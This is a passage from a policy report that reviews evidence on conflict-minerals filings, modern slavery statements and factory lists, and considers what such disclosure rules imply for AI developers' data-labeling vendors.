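| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 53% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 62% |

These percentages are estimates from samples, with margins of error of up to ten points, so the changes between them may not mean much. But after ten years of filings, most companies that tried to find out where their minerals came from could not.

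Companies knew even less about whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. In 2015 about 97 percent of those that did due diligence could not determine this. In 2023 an estimated 15 percent could, and all of them reported that their minerals had not. None of the 100 companies in GAO's sample that year called its products "DRC conflict free", a claim that would have required an audit. Seven of the 1,017 companies that filed submitted an audit anyway.

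Some of this uncertainty is real. A manufacturer may have around a thousand suppliers, and it usually can't look up a supplier's filing, because only companies that report to the SEC have to file. SMART Technologies had to contact 303 suppliers. Globalstar, a satellite company, got answers from 63 of its 66 suppliers, but 32 of those said they didn't know the source.

Other companies seem to have used the uncertainty as an excuse. Maciá, who classified all 3,834 filings from 2014 to 2016, found many of the investigations haphazard and the reports sloppy. Some companies heard back from every supplier but disclosed nothing about what the suppliers told them. Navistar, a truck maker, declined to name any smelters because its suppliers had listed all the smelters they used, without specifying which ones had supplied the metal in Navistar's parts.

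Navistar had identified a real problem with the lists that other companies published. The average list in Baik and colleagues' data had 170 smelters on it, while their main analysis of smelters covered only 301 in total. A list that names more than half of the known smelters describes the industry more than it describes one company's suppliers. An AI developer could publish an equally unhelpful list by naming every subcontractor that any of its labeling vendors had ever used.

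The reporting was expensive for what it produced. The SEC forecast that the first year would cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion in total, while the National Association of Manufacturers, which sued to stop the rule, forecast $9 billion to $16 billion. The number of companies filing fell by about a quarter between 2014 and 2022. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market account for some of the drop, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies may also have stopped filing because they didn't expect to be punished.

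### What investors and customers did with the reports

Maciá sorted companies' filings into low-risk, high-risk and undeterminable groups, then compared each company's share price in the days around its filing with the price predicted from the market's movements. Shares did better than predicted after high-risk disclosures and worse after low-risk ones. Congress had hoped instead that the reports would drive investors and customers away from companies that might be funding armed groups.

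Revenues followed the same pattern, though the article is inconsistent about whether that result is statistically significant. The proportion of companies in the high-risk group also rose over the three years. Much of that rise probably came from companies learning more about their suppliers and moving out of the undeterminable group, rather than from companies buying from riskier suppliers.

Maciá's explanation rests on how hard it is to trace a supply chain. A company claiming to have no risk may look careless or dishonest to readers, while one that admits to a risk looks candid, and perhaps more serious about profit. This is plausible for investors, but less so for ordinary shoppers, who would have had to change what they bought because of a securities filing. The average filing in Baik and colleagues' data was downloaded 84 times a year, excluding downloads by automated programs. The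 companies in the high-risk group may have been growing faster for other reasons.

Other studies of the same filings reached different results. Elayan and colleagues found that share prices fell when companies disclosed that they bought from the DRC, and Swift and colleagues found that companies able to identify their suppliers were more profitable. Maciá objects that Elayan's study used one year of data and did not separate certified sources from uncertified ones, and that Swift's measured how well a company knew its suppliers, not whether it might be funding a war. Together, the three studies give a company little reason to expect investors to punish it for a bad report.

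Good conduct did seem to raise revenue for one group of companies. The Responsible Sourcing Network, a nonprofit, read some of the reports and scored companies on their due diligence and their plans. Companies with good scores had higher revenues in the following quarters. Better-run companies may both score well and sell more, so the scores may not have caused the difference. But the nonprofit read reports that customers would not have read themselves, and it judged companies on their procedures instead of on whether they could prove their products were conflict-free. Stanford's transparency index and Fairwork's ratings could provide similar assessments of labeling if developers named enough vendors to compare.

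### Why the smelter mattered

Suppose a company sells headphones. It buys circuit boards from an assembler, which buys capacitors from a component maker, which buys tantalum from a smelter. The smelter buys ore from exporters, who buy it from traders, who buy it from people digging with hand tools. The headphone company can't inspect the mines. A Congolese official estimated that the DRC alone has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for the four minerals, many in remote and dangerous places.

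But it can ask which smelters its suppliers use. There are only a few hundred smelters and refiners, and nearly all the ore has to pass through one, which is why GAO has called them a "choke point". They are also the last place where anyone can establish a mineral's origin. Ore carries chemical and geological traces of the ground it came from, but smelting and refining remove them, so no one can then tell Congolese tin from Indonesian tin.

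The electronics industry's trade association set up a shared audit program so that companies would not each have to audit the same smelters. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, which now runs the program, has independent auditors check where each smelter gets its minerals and publishes a list of the smelters that pass. A buyer can compare this list with the smelters its suppliers report. In 2014 the US Department of Commerce published a list of all known processing facilities worldwide.

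Once smelters were named publicly, companies could tell their suppliers to buy only from those that had passed an audit, and each supplier could pass the same demand to the next. An estimated 79 percent of the companies that filed in 2023 used data from such an audit program, and one of them told the SEC that it had removed every smelter that didn't conform. Because many buyers share the same few smelters, a small number of demanding companies can have a large effect. Baik and colleagues cite a simulation by Mizuno and colleagues in which only 3 percent of firms in the eight leading industrial countries complied with the rules, and the flow of conflict minerals among those countries fell by 97 percent. Real buyers are less consistent than simulated ones, but the simulation shows why the shape of the supply network matters. It isn't obvious that AI labeling has a similar stage, where many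 buyers share a few suppliers.

The smelter system has weaknesses too. Smelters regard their sources as commercially sensitive, so some audit programs tell buyers only whether a smelter's sources are high or low risk, without naming the countries. Some smelters have left the programs, arguing that the SEC's rule doesn't apply to many of their customers.

An audit is also only as reliable as the records that arrive with the ore. Many mines ship minerals in tagged bags, and smugglers have put genuine tags on illicit ore. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had let through minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups. In 2023 United Nations investigators found that checks on tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, a province in the eastern DRC.

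### Whether companies bought differently

Baik and colleagues provide the best evidence that disclosure changed what companies and smelters did. Among companies that reported the figures, the average share of smelters with conflict-free certification rose from 45 percent in 2014 to 82 percent in 2018. The share of companies with a policy of dropping risky smelters that wouldn't improve rose from 45 percent in 2015 to 64 percent in 2017.

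The first increase could have happened even if companies kept the same suppliers, because the number of certified smelters in the study's data rose from 64 to 174 over the same period. That would still be a real effect of the demand for certification, since the smelters had to open their records to auditors. However, fewer than half of the companies named their smelters, and those that did may have been the most careful.

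To test whether public attention affected sourcing, the researchers counted downloads of each company's filing from the SEC's website. They looked at the company's sourcing two years later, to allow time for it to change suppliers and report the results. For every 100 additional downloads, the share of certified smelters was 1.2 percentage points higher. Companies were also 4.5 percent more likely to have dropped risky smelters or to have a policy of doing so.

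The effect is small. An extra 100 downloads is more than most filings got in a year, and 1.2 points is a tiny part of the 37-point rise between 2014 and 2018. Companies with more downloads may also have already been under pressure from campaigners in other ways, although the researchers controlled for company size and finances. But download counts exclude anyone who read the report on the company's own website or heard about it from a campaign group, so they may understate the attention companies received.

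The study also found that about 23 more companies listed a smelter once it had been certified. The researchers treat this as higher demand for the smelter's products. But Maciá noticed that many companies published the names of only their certified smelters. Tesla said it did this to give those smelters credit and encourage the others to catch up. If many companies followed Tesla's practice, certification would put a smelter on more lists even if nobody bought more from it.

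Despite these doubts, the evidence of change is stronger at the smelters than anywhere else in the supply chain. Smelters had a reason to undergo audits because they could earn a certificate, and the published results let buyers put pressure on smelters they had no direct contract with.

### How researchers measured the violence

Buying from certified smelters was only a means to an end. Congress wanted less violence, and researchers disagree about whether the rule helped.

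Baik and colleagues reach the most positive conclusion. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometers across, and used a public database to record violent events in each square from 2010 to 2019, which gave 103,240 observations, one per square per year. They counted a square as a mining region if it or a bordering square had a large mine.

Wars start and stop for many reasons, so comparing violence before and after the first reports would be misleading. The researchers instead used a triple-difference design, which compares changes over time, across countries, and between mining and other regions. The invented figures below show how it works, using the average number of violent events per square.

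| Type of region | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered country, mining | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Covered country, not mining | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Other country, mining | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Other country, not mining | 2 | 3 | +1 |

In the covered countries, the change in mining regions was one event lower than the change elsewhere. In the other countries, it was one event higher. The triple difference is the gap between these two results:

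(0 − 1) − (2 − 1) = −2

The design removes the effects of anything that affected a whole country, such as an election, and anything that affected mining regions everywhere, such as a jump in metal prices. The remaining difference estimates the effect of the rule, provided that nothing else changed only in the covered countries' mining regions.

In the real data, the chance of at least one violent event in a year was 3.3 percentage points lower in the covered countries' mining regions than the other changes would have predicted. A second model, which counted events, gave a coefficient of −0.424, a relative reduction of about 35 percent (exp(−0.424) − 1 = −0.346). It used only 41,690 of the observations because it had to drop squares where the number of events never varied.

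The 35 percent figure doesn't necessarily mean that violence fell in the covered mining regions. In the invented example, the method produces a reduction of two events even though violence there didn't fall at all. According to a footnote in the paper, something similar may have happened in reality, with violence staying fairly stable in the covered regions while it got worse in the mining regions of other countries.

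Another problem is that the map showed large industrial mines, while GAO chose to study small mines worked by hand because armed groups interfere with those more. The map also couldn't reliably separate the four conflict minerals from others.

### Why other studies found more violence

Three earlier studies found that Section 1502 had increased violence. Parker and Vadheim (2017) studied its effects up to 2012 and found that armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians. They attribute this to groups replacing lost mining income by robbing people. Stoop and colleagues (2018) found more battles, looting and attacks on civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines. Bloem (2023), using data through 2016, found that the probability of conflict in the DRC roughly doubled.

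Bloem also found 42 to 51 percent fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers had visited. Miners who lost their income may have had more reason to join an armed group. Labelers don't face that danger, but they could easily lose work in the same way. A developer that had to name a vendor with a bad reputation might find it cheaper to leave the vendor than to improve conditions there, as Google left Appen after Appen's labelers won a raise.

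GAO's own analysis covers the longest period, from July 2004 to December 2022. GAO compared the eastern DRC territories that the rule was most likely to affect with others nearby, month by month. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence, and some evidence that violence had spread to territories with gold mines. In a separate analysis of eight neighboring countries, it found that the rule had probably made no difference.

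| Study | Period in which it looked for effects | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2010 to 2012 | Territories in the eastern DRC | More looting and attacks on civilians |
| Stoop and colleagues | The first years after 2010 | Territories in the eastern DRC | More violence around gold mines |
| Bloem | 2010 to 2016 | Covered and other countries | Conflict in the DRC about twice as likely |
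| Baik and colleagues | 2015 to 2019 | Mining and other regions across Africa | 35% fewer events in covered mining regions, relative to others |
| GAO | 2010 to 2022 | Territories in the eastern DRC | No reduction, and a spread toward gold mines |

Much of the disagreement comes from the starting date. The earlier studies and GAO measure effects from 2010, when Congress passed the law, because companies and governments began to react before anyone had to file. In September of that year, the DRC's president banned mining in three eastern provinces, and the ban lasted until March 2011. Those provinces make up most of the areas that researchers count as affected, so the harm from the ban is hard to separate from the harm from the American law. Baik and colleagues start in 2015, after the first reports, so their "before" period includes the ban and its aftermath.

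A study that starts in 2010 estimates the effect of the whole episode, including the initial panic, while one that starts in 2015 estimates what the reports added after the panic. Both could be right, since the law may have done harm at first and the filings may have helped a little later.

The SEC made a similar complaint about GAO's work, arguing that GAO had blamed the disclosure rule for effects of the law behind it and that GAO's statistics were flawed. GAO changed parts of its model and tested whether the general rise in violence after 2017 had distorted the results, but its findings stayed much the same.

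An armed group might also leave a mine and start robbing travelers far away, so that violence falls in the mining region and rises outside it. The triple-difference design would count both changes as improvements, although the group has only moved. Baik and colleagues reduce this problem by counting the squares next to a mine as part of the mining region, but they can't rule out moves over longer distances.

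### Violence around the gold mines

The studies agree more closely when they separate gold from tin, tantalum and tungsten. Baik and colleagues ran a second analysis of the eastern DRC alone, using a map of small mines that identified the mineral at each one. After 2014, each tin, tantalum or tungsten mine in an affected territory was associated with a 0.3-point lower chance of violence in a given month, while each gold mine was associated with a 0.1-point higher chance. For a territory with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, they reported a 22.8 percent reduction.

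That figure leaves out another result in the same table. The chance of violence in all the affected territories also rose by 10.7 percentage points compared with other parts of the eastern DRC. In a territory with no gold and 27 tin, tantalum or tungsten mines, about the average among those that had any, the mines would offset roughly 8 of those points, leaving violence slightly more likely than before. By these estimates, a territory would need about 36 such mines and no gold mines to offset the whole increase. So in the area where the armed groups are concentrated, the most favorable study looks much closer to GAO's findings than its 35 percent figure suggests.

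Other evidence points to some improvement around mines for the three minerals that companies could trace. A 2017 State Department cable reported fewer armed groups and less crime around those mines, but no such change around gold mines. In a 2020 study, households in areas with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers but did not report feeling safer. Researchers who visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 found soldiers, armed groups or criminal networks interfering at 35 percent of the tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and at 55 percent of the gold sites.

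Gold is much harder to control. A small amount is valuable and easy to carry, and anyone with simple equipment can melt it, so a trader can erase its origin long before it reaches a refinery that an auditor might visit. Legal export from small mines can cost 12 to 19 percent of the gold's value, which gives traders a reason to smuggle it. Most of it leaves through neighboring countries, usually for Dubai, and much ends up as jewelry in the Middle East and Asia, where buyers don't have to file with the SEC.

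Minerals are also only one source of money for the armed groups, which tax crops, charge people at roadblocks and kidnap for ransom. Experts on the region told GAO they wouldn't expect a disclosure rule on its own to reduce the violence much, given the ethnic tensions, weak government and foreign backing that help sustain it. The better test is whether the rule made the minerals trade less useful to armed groups. It probably did to some extent for tin, tantalum and tungsten, but armed groups could turn to gold, which the rule barely reached. A labeling law that covered only direct vendors could leave a similar gap, because vendors could move the worst-paid work to subcontractors that nobody had to name.

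## What modern slavery statements changed

The conflict minerals rule got many companies to list their smelters. Three modern slavery laws, in California, the United Kingdom and Australia, only require large companies to tell the public what they do about forced labor and human trafficking in their supply chains. The companies don't have to name any suppliers. The British and Australian laws cover companies that sell services, so they can apply to an AI developer that makes no physical product.

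The UK Home Office's guidance for companies, *Transparency in supply chains a practical guide*, describes modern slavery as exploitation that people can't refuse or leave because of threats, violence, coercion, deception or abuse of power. Low pay and long hours don't qualify by themselves.

### What each law requires

| Law | Who has to report | What the company has to disclose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
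| California, 2010 | Retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts above $100 million | How far, if at all, it verifies its supply chain, audits suppliers, gets certifications from them, holds its staff to standards and trains them | The attorney general can ask a court to order compliance |
| UK, 2015 | Companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million | The steps it took that year, or the fact that it took none | A minister can ask a court to order compliance |
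| Australia, 2018 | Organizations with annual revenue of at least A$100 million | Its structure and supply chains, the risks, its actions, how it judges whether they work, and how it consulted the companies it controls | No fine; a minister can ask for an explanation and publish the names of those that don't comply |

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act requires companies to address five fixed topics, but a retailer that doesn't audit its suppliers can comply by saying so. Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act gives companies even more freedom. As the law firm Freshfields explains, a company must describe the steps it took during the year or state that it took none. The law suggests six topics, including risks, due diligence and training, but a company may skip all of them. The strict requirements are that the board approve the statement, a director sign it, and the company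 link to it prominently from its homepage.

*Modern Slavery Act* (2021), a review of the law's first five years by the nonprofit Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gives the example of Aramark, a catering and facilities company with 270,000 employees in 19 countries. Aramark's statement complied with the law even though it mostly discussed an audit platform in general terms and didn't describe any efforts to find or deal with modern slavery.

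An AI developer that earns £50 million a year and does some of its business in London could publish a page stating that it opposes forced labor, has a code of conduct for suppliers and trains its purchasing staff. If the board approved the page, a director signed it and the company linked to it from its homepage, it would satisfy section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act, even if it didn't mention that the company buys human judgments.

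Australia's Modern Slavery Act requires a company's statement to cover its supply chain and its risks, but the company can describe both by country and type of product, without identifying any firm.

According to the UK Government's *Modern Slavery Bill Factsheet*, the duty would "harness consumer and investor pressure", which the government expected to make up for the law's own lack of pressure. This could work only if companies published statements and readers could tell the good ones from the bad.

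### How many companies complied in Britain

No one knows exactly how many companies section 54 covers, because the government never published a list. Just Style, a clothing trade publication, puts the number between 11,000 and 18,000. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre estimated that about 40 percent of covered companies were not reporting. Large listed companies did better. Flynn and Walker found that 43 of the 350 biggest on the London Stock Exchange, or about 12 percent, had published no statement.

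The government wrote to companies that it would not tolerate noncompliance, but by early 2021 it had not sought any court orders. The law firm Linklaters still knew of none when it published *UK government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties for modern slavery reporting* (2026).

Most companies failed to meet even the formal requirements. The share that met all three rose from 19 percent in 2018 to 30 percent in 2020. If those figures count only companies that published a statement, fewer than one in five of all companies covered by the law fully complied. A company can fix a missing signature in an afternoon, so low compliance probably has more to do with the lack of enforcement than with the difficulty of tracing suppliers.

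In 2018, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre scored the hundred largest listed companies on 54 indicators. The average was 31 out of 100, while the retailer Marks & Spencer scored 78. Companies did worst on whether their efforts against modern slavery worked, averaging 17 percent. Fewer than half gave any information about the places, commodities or groups of workers most at risk, and only 15 percent reported dealing directly with workers or unions.

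About three-quarters of these companies said they had a way for people to complain, yet none reported receiving a complaint related to modern slavery. It seems more likely that the complaint systems didn't reach the workers who needed them, or that companies kept the complaints to themselves, than that nobody in any of those supply chains had cause to complain. A labeler who knows her client only by a code name would likewise not know which AI developer's hotline to call.

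Many companies reused their old text. A study by the International Corporate Accountability Roundtable, a coalition of human rights groups, compared British statements from 2017 and 2018, according to Just Style. Of 150 companies, 54 percent had produced a new statement, and 42 percent of those had changed little or nothing, so only about 47 companies had published a substantially different statement. A careful company whose suppliers hadn't changed might have had little to add, but that can't explain why 69 companies had no new statement.

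### Suppliers missing from the statements

*Transparency in Supply Chains (TISC)*, by Pinnington, Meehan and Benstead of the universities of Liverpool and Manchester, reports what British companies wrote about their suppliers. The researchers studied 190 statements and published detailed results for 95, all from companies that sell to the government, which has more ways than a shopper to press a company about its conduct. They compared each statement with 42 criteria from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities.

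In 93 of the 95 statements, the company described no past effort or future plan to map its supply chain beyond its direct suppliers. Nine statements met the basic standard for general openness, and 80 showed no meaningful transparency. Companies wrote more about their own policies and training, which cost less to address. Whistl, a delivery company, described its criminal record checks and references for employees and contract workers. Those checks may be useful for a firm that handles people's mail, but they can't reveal forced labor at a supplier.

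Hewlett Packard and Microsoft were the best examples. Both published how many audits they had carried out and how many problems the audits found. HP reported signs of modern slavery at eight suppliers, including recruitment fees paid by workers and, at one supplier, withheld passports. The passage that the researchers quote doesn't name the suppliers, but readers could ask about the numbers the following year.

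Pinnington and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a poor statement. A company may not have found out who its suppliers are, or it may know and prefer not to publish the information. They think governments and investors should reward companies for finding problems and for admitting what they don't yet know, since a company that reports "no issues found" may not have looked.

An AI developer knows which labeling vendors it pays directly, so it can't cite ignorance as a reason for refusing to name them. But it might not know about a recruiter like Crossing Hurdles. A law could distinguish refusal from ignorance by requiring developers to publish their direct vendors and state whether they had traced the rest of their labeling supply chain. None of the three modern slavery laws does this.

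### Compulsory topics in Australia

Australia's law came later and had stricter rules on content, so it provides a rough test of whether requiring companies to cover certain topics improves their statements. Altiorem's *The Modern Slavery Act* summarizes *Paper Promises*, in which academics and human rights groups evaluated early statements from 102 companies. They chose companies that bought garments from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand or fresh produce from Australia, because all four trades had known problems with forced labor.

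Most organizations that had to report did so, a better record than Britain's. But only about half of the 102 companies acknowledged buying from a high-risk sector. Among the garment companies, one in four mentioned the risk of Uyghur forced labor in China, and only Nike addressed the public allegations about its own supply chain. Very few companies had a meaningful plan to check whether their efforts worked.

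*Broken Promises*, the evaluators' 2022 follow-up, covered the second year of statements. It found that about two-thirds of companies still failed to meet the compulsory reporting requirements, and that companies had left more than half of their promises from the year before unfulfilled. John McMillan's official review in 2023 found no hard evidence that the law had meaningfully changed the lives of people in modern slavery.

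The evaluators already knew the risks in these four trades, so they could tell when a company had left out something obvious, which a reader of an ordinary statement usually can't do. Readers of a developer's account of its labelers would have the same difficulty. Someone who knew that a vendor had left Kenyan workers unpaid could notice that the account omitted this, but only if they also knew that the developer used that vendor.

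Malaysian glove workers got money back, but not because of modern slavery statements. Altiorem describes how the investment company BlackRock called for directors to be removed at the world's largest maker of medical gloves. US customs then banned imports from several glove makers. In one case, the remedy included better housing and the repayment of more than $30 million in illegal recruitment fees. Problems such as passport confiscation continued in the industry, but the customs action achieved more for those workers than anything the evaluators found in the 102 statements. To enforce the bans, customs officers had to know which companies made the gloves.

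### Whether companies behaved differently

A company might change its buying without describing the change well, so poor statements don't prove that the laws had no effect. Birkey and colleagues (2018) studied 105 retailers' disclosures under the California law and found that most complied, but that the disclosures were largely symbolic and more useful for managing the company's image than for informing readers. Guoman She (2022) compared companies that the law covered with others that it didn't, before and after it took effect, and found that the covered companies increased their checks on suppliers and that their suppliers' human rights records improved.

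Share prices are a third kind of evidence. *Shareholder wealth effects of modern slavery regulation* (Cousins, Dutordoir and colleagues, 2019) studied the share prices of 357 British companies around eight events in the UK law's adoption. Like Maciá's analysis of conflict minerals filings, this event study compared share prices with what the market's movements would predict. It found no significant reaction to any one event or to all eight together.

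| Study | Law | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkey and colleagues | California | Text of disclosures | Mostly symbolic |
| She | California | Checks on suppliers and suppliers' records | Both improved |
| Cousins and colleagues | UK | Share prices as the law was adopted | No overall reaction |
| Pinnington and colleagues | UK | Text of statements | Little about suppliers |
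| *Paper Promises* | Australia | Text of statements | Half missed obvious risks |

Studies of companies' statements found little improvement, while the one study of their conduct found some. Both results can be true, because a company that has to tell the public whether it audits its suppliers may start auditing them to avoid an embarrassing answer, but say little about the audits in its statement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre accepts that a statement may leave out relevant policies and practices, so its conclusion that the vast majority of companies showed no significant improvement describes their reports better than it describes their behavior.

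The International Corporate Accountability Roundtable criticized all three laws but also found some benefits inside companies. Reporting duties made senior executives pay attention to forced labor, which often led to more money for the staff who work on it. Unions and campaigners could also track a company from year to year. These changes could produce the kind of improvement reported in She's study, though a larger compliance budget does not by itself mean that workers are treated better.

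The study by She also has a comparison group, which the reviews of statements lack. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of a law from a general rise in concern about forced labor. But any measure of suppliers' records depends on what journalists, campaigners and auditors uncover, and abuses at an obscure supplier, such as a labeling subcontractor that works under another name, may never enter the data.

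The kind of company matters too. California's law covers retailers and manufacturers, many of which have brands that shoppers recognize. According to Just Style, many of the British companies that failed to report don't sell to consumers. OpenAI and Google have well-known brands and might respond as retailers did, but most of their labeling vendors don't have well-known brands.

California's fixed questions may also have helped. Every company has to answer the same five, so a campaign group can easily list those that don't audit. British companies can choose what to write about, so there is less to compare. None of the studies tests this explanation directly, and Australia's disappointing results count against it somewhat, since its topics are fixed too.

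#### What investors already knew

Among the 205 companies with enough data in the British event study, shares did better at those with a good labor record, which the researchers judged from past incidents and existing policies. Shares also did better in industries with a high risk of slavery. Cousins and colleagues conclude that the law gave an advantage to companies that had already dealt with the problem.

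So investors distinguished between companies, much as the government had hoped, but they did it before any company had published a statement under the law, using information that was already available. How much a company had previously disclosed about its social responsibility made no difference to how its share price reacted.

By contrast, Birkey and colleagues found that retailers' shares fell when California passed its law. Investors may have expected higher costs from the first law of its kind. By the time Britain passed its own, many large companies already had some experience of such reporting, and section 54 required very little.

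Share prices are a poor guide to whether a law helped workers. The Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Jacobs and Singhal, cited by Cousins and colleagues, found that the collapse had no significant overall effect on the share prices of 39 clothing retailers that bought heavily from the country. An uninformative paragraph about labeling vendors is therefore unlikely to affect a company's share price.

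In theory, compulsory disclosure can also do harm. Cousins and colleagues describe a model by Kalkanci and Plambeck in which, under some conditions, a disclosure mandate makes suppliers' social and environmental impacts worse. This could happen if an AI developer that has to publish whatever it learns about its vendors' subcontractors decides not to ask about them.

### Where labelers fit

The California law applies only to a company's direct supply chain for tangible goods, so it doesn't cover preference data. Amazon may have to describe its checks on the factories that make its devices, but it doesn't have to discuss the people who compare answers for its Nova models. An AI company that sells only subscriptions has no tangible goods to report on.

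The British and Australian laws require both AI developers and labeling vendors to report if they are large enough. Appen, for example, is a vendor with headquarters in Australia and earns well over A$100 million a year. Vendors have to report on the risks to workers in their operations and supply chains, but the laws don't require them to identify the AI companies that buy the labels.

Even a relatively good statement, such as Microsoft's, could leave labelers out. Microsoft was one of two companies that Pinnington and colleagues praised for publishing audit figures, and Silva's map of data work connects it to about 15 vendors. Readers can't tell from a total number of audits how many took place at labeling vendors. They would need the figures broken down by type of supplier to find out, and the vendors' names to compare the audits with what workers say.

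Much of what labelers complain about falls outside these laws. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre points out that section 54 doesn't require companies to disclose worker misclassification or purchasing practices that push down pay. Both are among the main grievances in labeling. Even if the workers suing Scale AI and Surge AI are right, a developer could truthfully report that it found no modern slavery at either firm.

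Faustine Makira's case is closer to the definition of forced labor. The former Kenyan data worker believed that naming her clients could put her in jail, which is a kind of threat. But the threat was against speaking about the work, not leaving it, so a company could reasonably argue that it wasn't forced labor. A law written for the worst abuses isn't well suited to an industry whose usual problems are less extreme.

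Modern slavery statements do not cover the labelers' judgments. A developer could check every vendor twice a year and report that it treats its labelers well without disclosing how those labelers decide which answers are harmful.

### From statements to enforceable duties

By late 2026 Britain, Australia and the EU, the three governments most involved in this kind of regulation outside the United States, had all adopted or proposed rules that go beyond reporting. Britain updated its guidance on statements in 2025 but left their content voluntary. It then took up two separate reforms, one that strengthens the statements and one that would require companies to act.

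According to Linklaters, the June 2026 version of the Immigration and Asylum Bill would require a company's modern slavery statement to cover its supply chains, risks, policies, due diligence, training and effectiveness. The person who signs the statement would have to declare it accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief. A company that failed to comply without a reasonable excuse could be fined up to £1 million or 1 percent of its turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum fine would be £100 million.

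The fine would make it harder for a company to publish nothing, but the bill would still allow it to write very little. On several topics, the company could state that the risk doesn't exist, or explain why it has taken no action. The bill wouldn't require it to name its suppliers. A director who signs "to the best of my knowledge" wouldn't have to find out which subcontractors a labeling vendor uses.

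Research on other reporting laws gives some reason to doubt that penalties alone will improve what companies report. Chelli and colleagues (2018) compared environmental reporting in France and Canada. French companies faced a stricter law and complied more, but their reports had little substance. Spain had a tougher law than Britain, but Bebbington and colleagues (2012) found better environmental reporting in Britain, apparently because British companies took their voluntary guidance more seriously.

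The *Immigration and Asylum Bill Policy Brief* (2026) from the UK's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner welcomed the bill's transparency rules but called for more. The bill reached the House of Lords on November 18, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). It will also need secondary legislation, and Browne Jacobson's *Tackling modern slavery* (2026) warned in the summer that new rules might not be in place until 2027.

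In a second, more ambitious reform, the British government plans to make companies with a global turnover above £350 million identify, assess and address human rights abuses and labor exploitation in their supply chains. The requirement would cover foreign companies with that much turnover in the UK. In *Responsible Business Conduct* on November 4, the business secretary, Reynolds (2026), called the country's framework "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures".

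This plan suits labeling better than section 54 does. It covers services, and "labour exploitation" is broad enough to include some abuses that fall short of slavery. A developer would have to look into a vendor's conduct and act on what it found. But the government has so far described no duty to publish vendors' names. The regulator's power to order withdrawals from the market applies to goods made with forced labor, which wouldn't include a chatbot, so enforcement would depend largely on penalties that the government hasn't yet set out. It has promised to introduce the measures only when parliamentary time allows.

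#### A new offense in Australia

*“Red tape”: Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Australia plans to add civil penalties for companies that ignore their existing reporting duties. The government also wants to make it a crime for a company with revenue above A$100 million to fail to prevent modern slavery in its supply chain. A company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps. The government consulted on the details until September 25, including remedies for victims and agreements that would let it defer a prosecution, according to *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for ‘failure to prevent’ modern slavery* (Carolino, 2026).

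The UK's Bribery Act of 2010 set a precedent for this approach by making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent bribery. LeBaron and Rühmkorf (2017) compared it with section 54 and found that the Bribery Act had led to much larger changes in company policy, which companies had passed on to their suppliers. The comparison isn't perfect, since a bribe usually benefits the company that pays it and leaves a trail in its accounts. Still, it suggests that legal liability changes company policy more than a duty to report on one's efforts does.

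The Business Council of Australia argues that criminal penalties put paperwork ahead of fixing the problem. The worry is fair, because a company that needs to prove it took reasonable steps will record every step, useful or not. But a developer would struggle to show it had taken reasonable steps at a subcontractor it had never identified. The offense would therefore give it a reason to identify its subcontractors, though it would not have to disclose what it learned.

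#### Pressure from tariffs and the EU's retreat

Much of the recent pressure for stronger laws came from American trade policy rather than from readers of companies' statements. BSS's *Australia to toughen modern slavery penalty after US tariff threat* (2026) links Australia's announcement of tougher penalties to a threat of tariffs. The UK Parliament's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026) notes that the US administration had cited weak safeguards against forced labor to justify new tariffs. The parliamentary committee involved had pressed for stronger rules since a hearing with Shein, the online clothing retailer. Shein's representative repeatedly declined to confirm whether its products contained Chinese cotton, a question the Modern Slavery Act didn't oblige the company to answer.

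Tariffs apply to goods, so this pressure has little to do with labeling, and it may lead the new laws to focus on goods too. Browne Jacobson describes the EU's Forced Labour Regulation as an outright product ban. From December 2027, it will let authorities remove products made with forced labor from the EU market. The regulation probably could not be applied to a chatbot subscription, even if investigators found forced labor among the people who trained the model.

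The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive fits labeling better. It requires large companies to look for and address human rights harms among their suppliers. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to narrow it to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. It will apply from July 2029. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are large enough to be covered, but many smaller developers will not be.

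The negotiators also dropped the requirement for companies to map their supply chains comprehensively. Companies can instead start with a general search for the areas where harm is most likely, using reasonably available information. This will save them money on checking low-risk suppliers, but a developer could easily conclude that its risks lie in chip factories and never examine the recruiters and subcontractors that supply its labelers.

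## What happened when companies published supplier lists

In 2005 several clothing and shoe companies began to publish the names and addresses of the factories that made their products. Such a list doesn't commit a company to any standard for wages or safety, but union organizers can use it to find the factories. A company can publish a modern slavery statement every year without telling anyone where its suppliers are.

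Like the smelter lists, these factory lists are evidence only about working conditions.

### Nike and Levi Strauss change their minds

In the 1990s, American students worked with the garment union UNITE to find out where companies made clothing with university logos. The brands refused to release the information, calling their factory contracts proprietary. The students then founded United Students Against Sweatshops to use their power as customers, according to the Institute for Public Relations' summary of a case study by David Doorey, a labor law professor in Toronto. Levi Strauss, which had adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1991, was also strongly averse to publishing their names.

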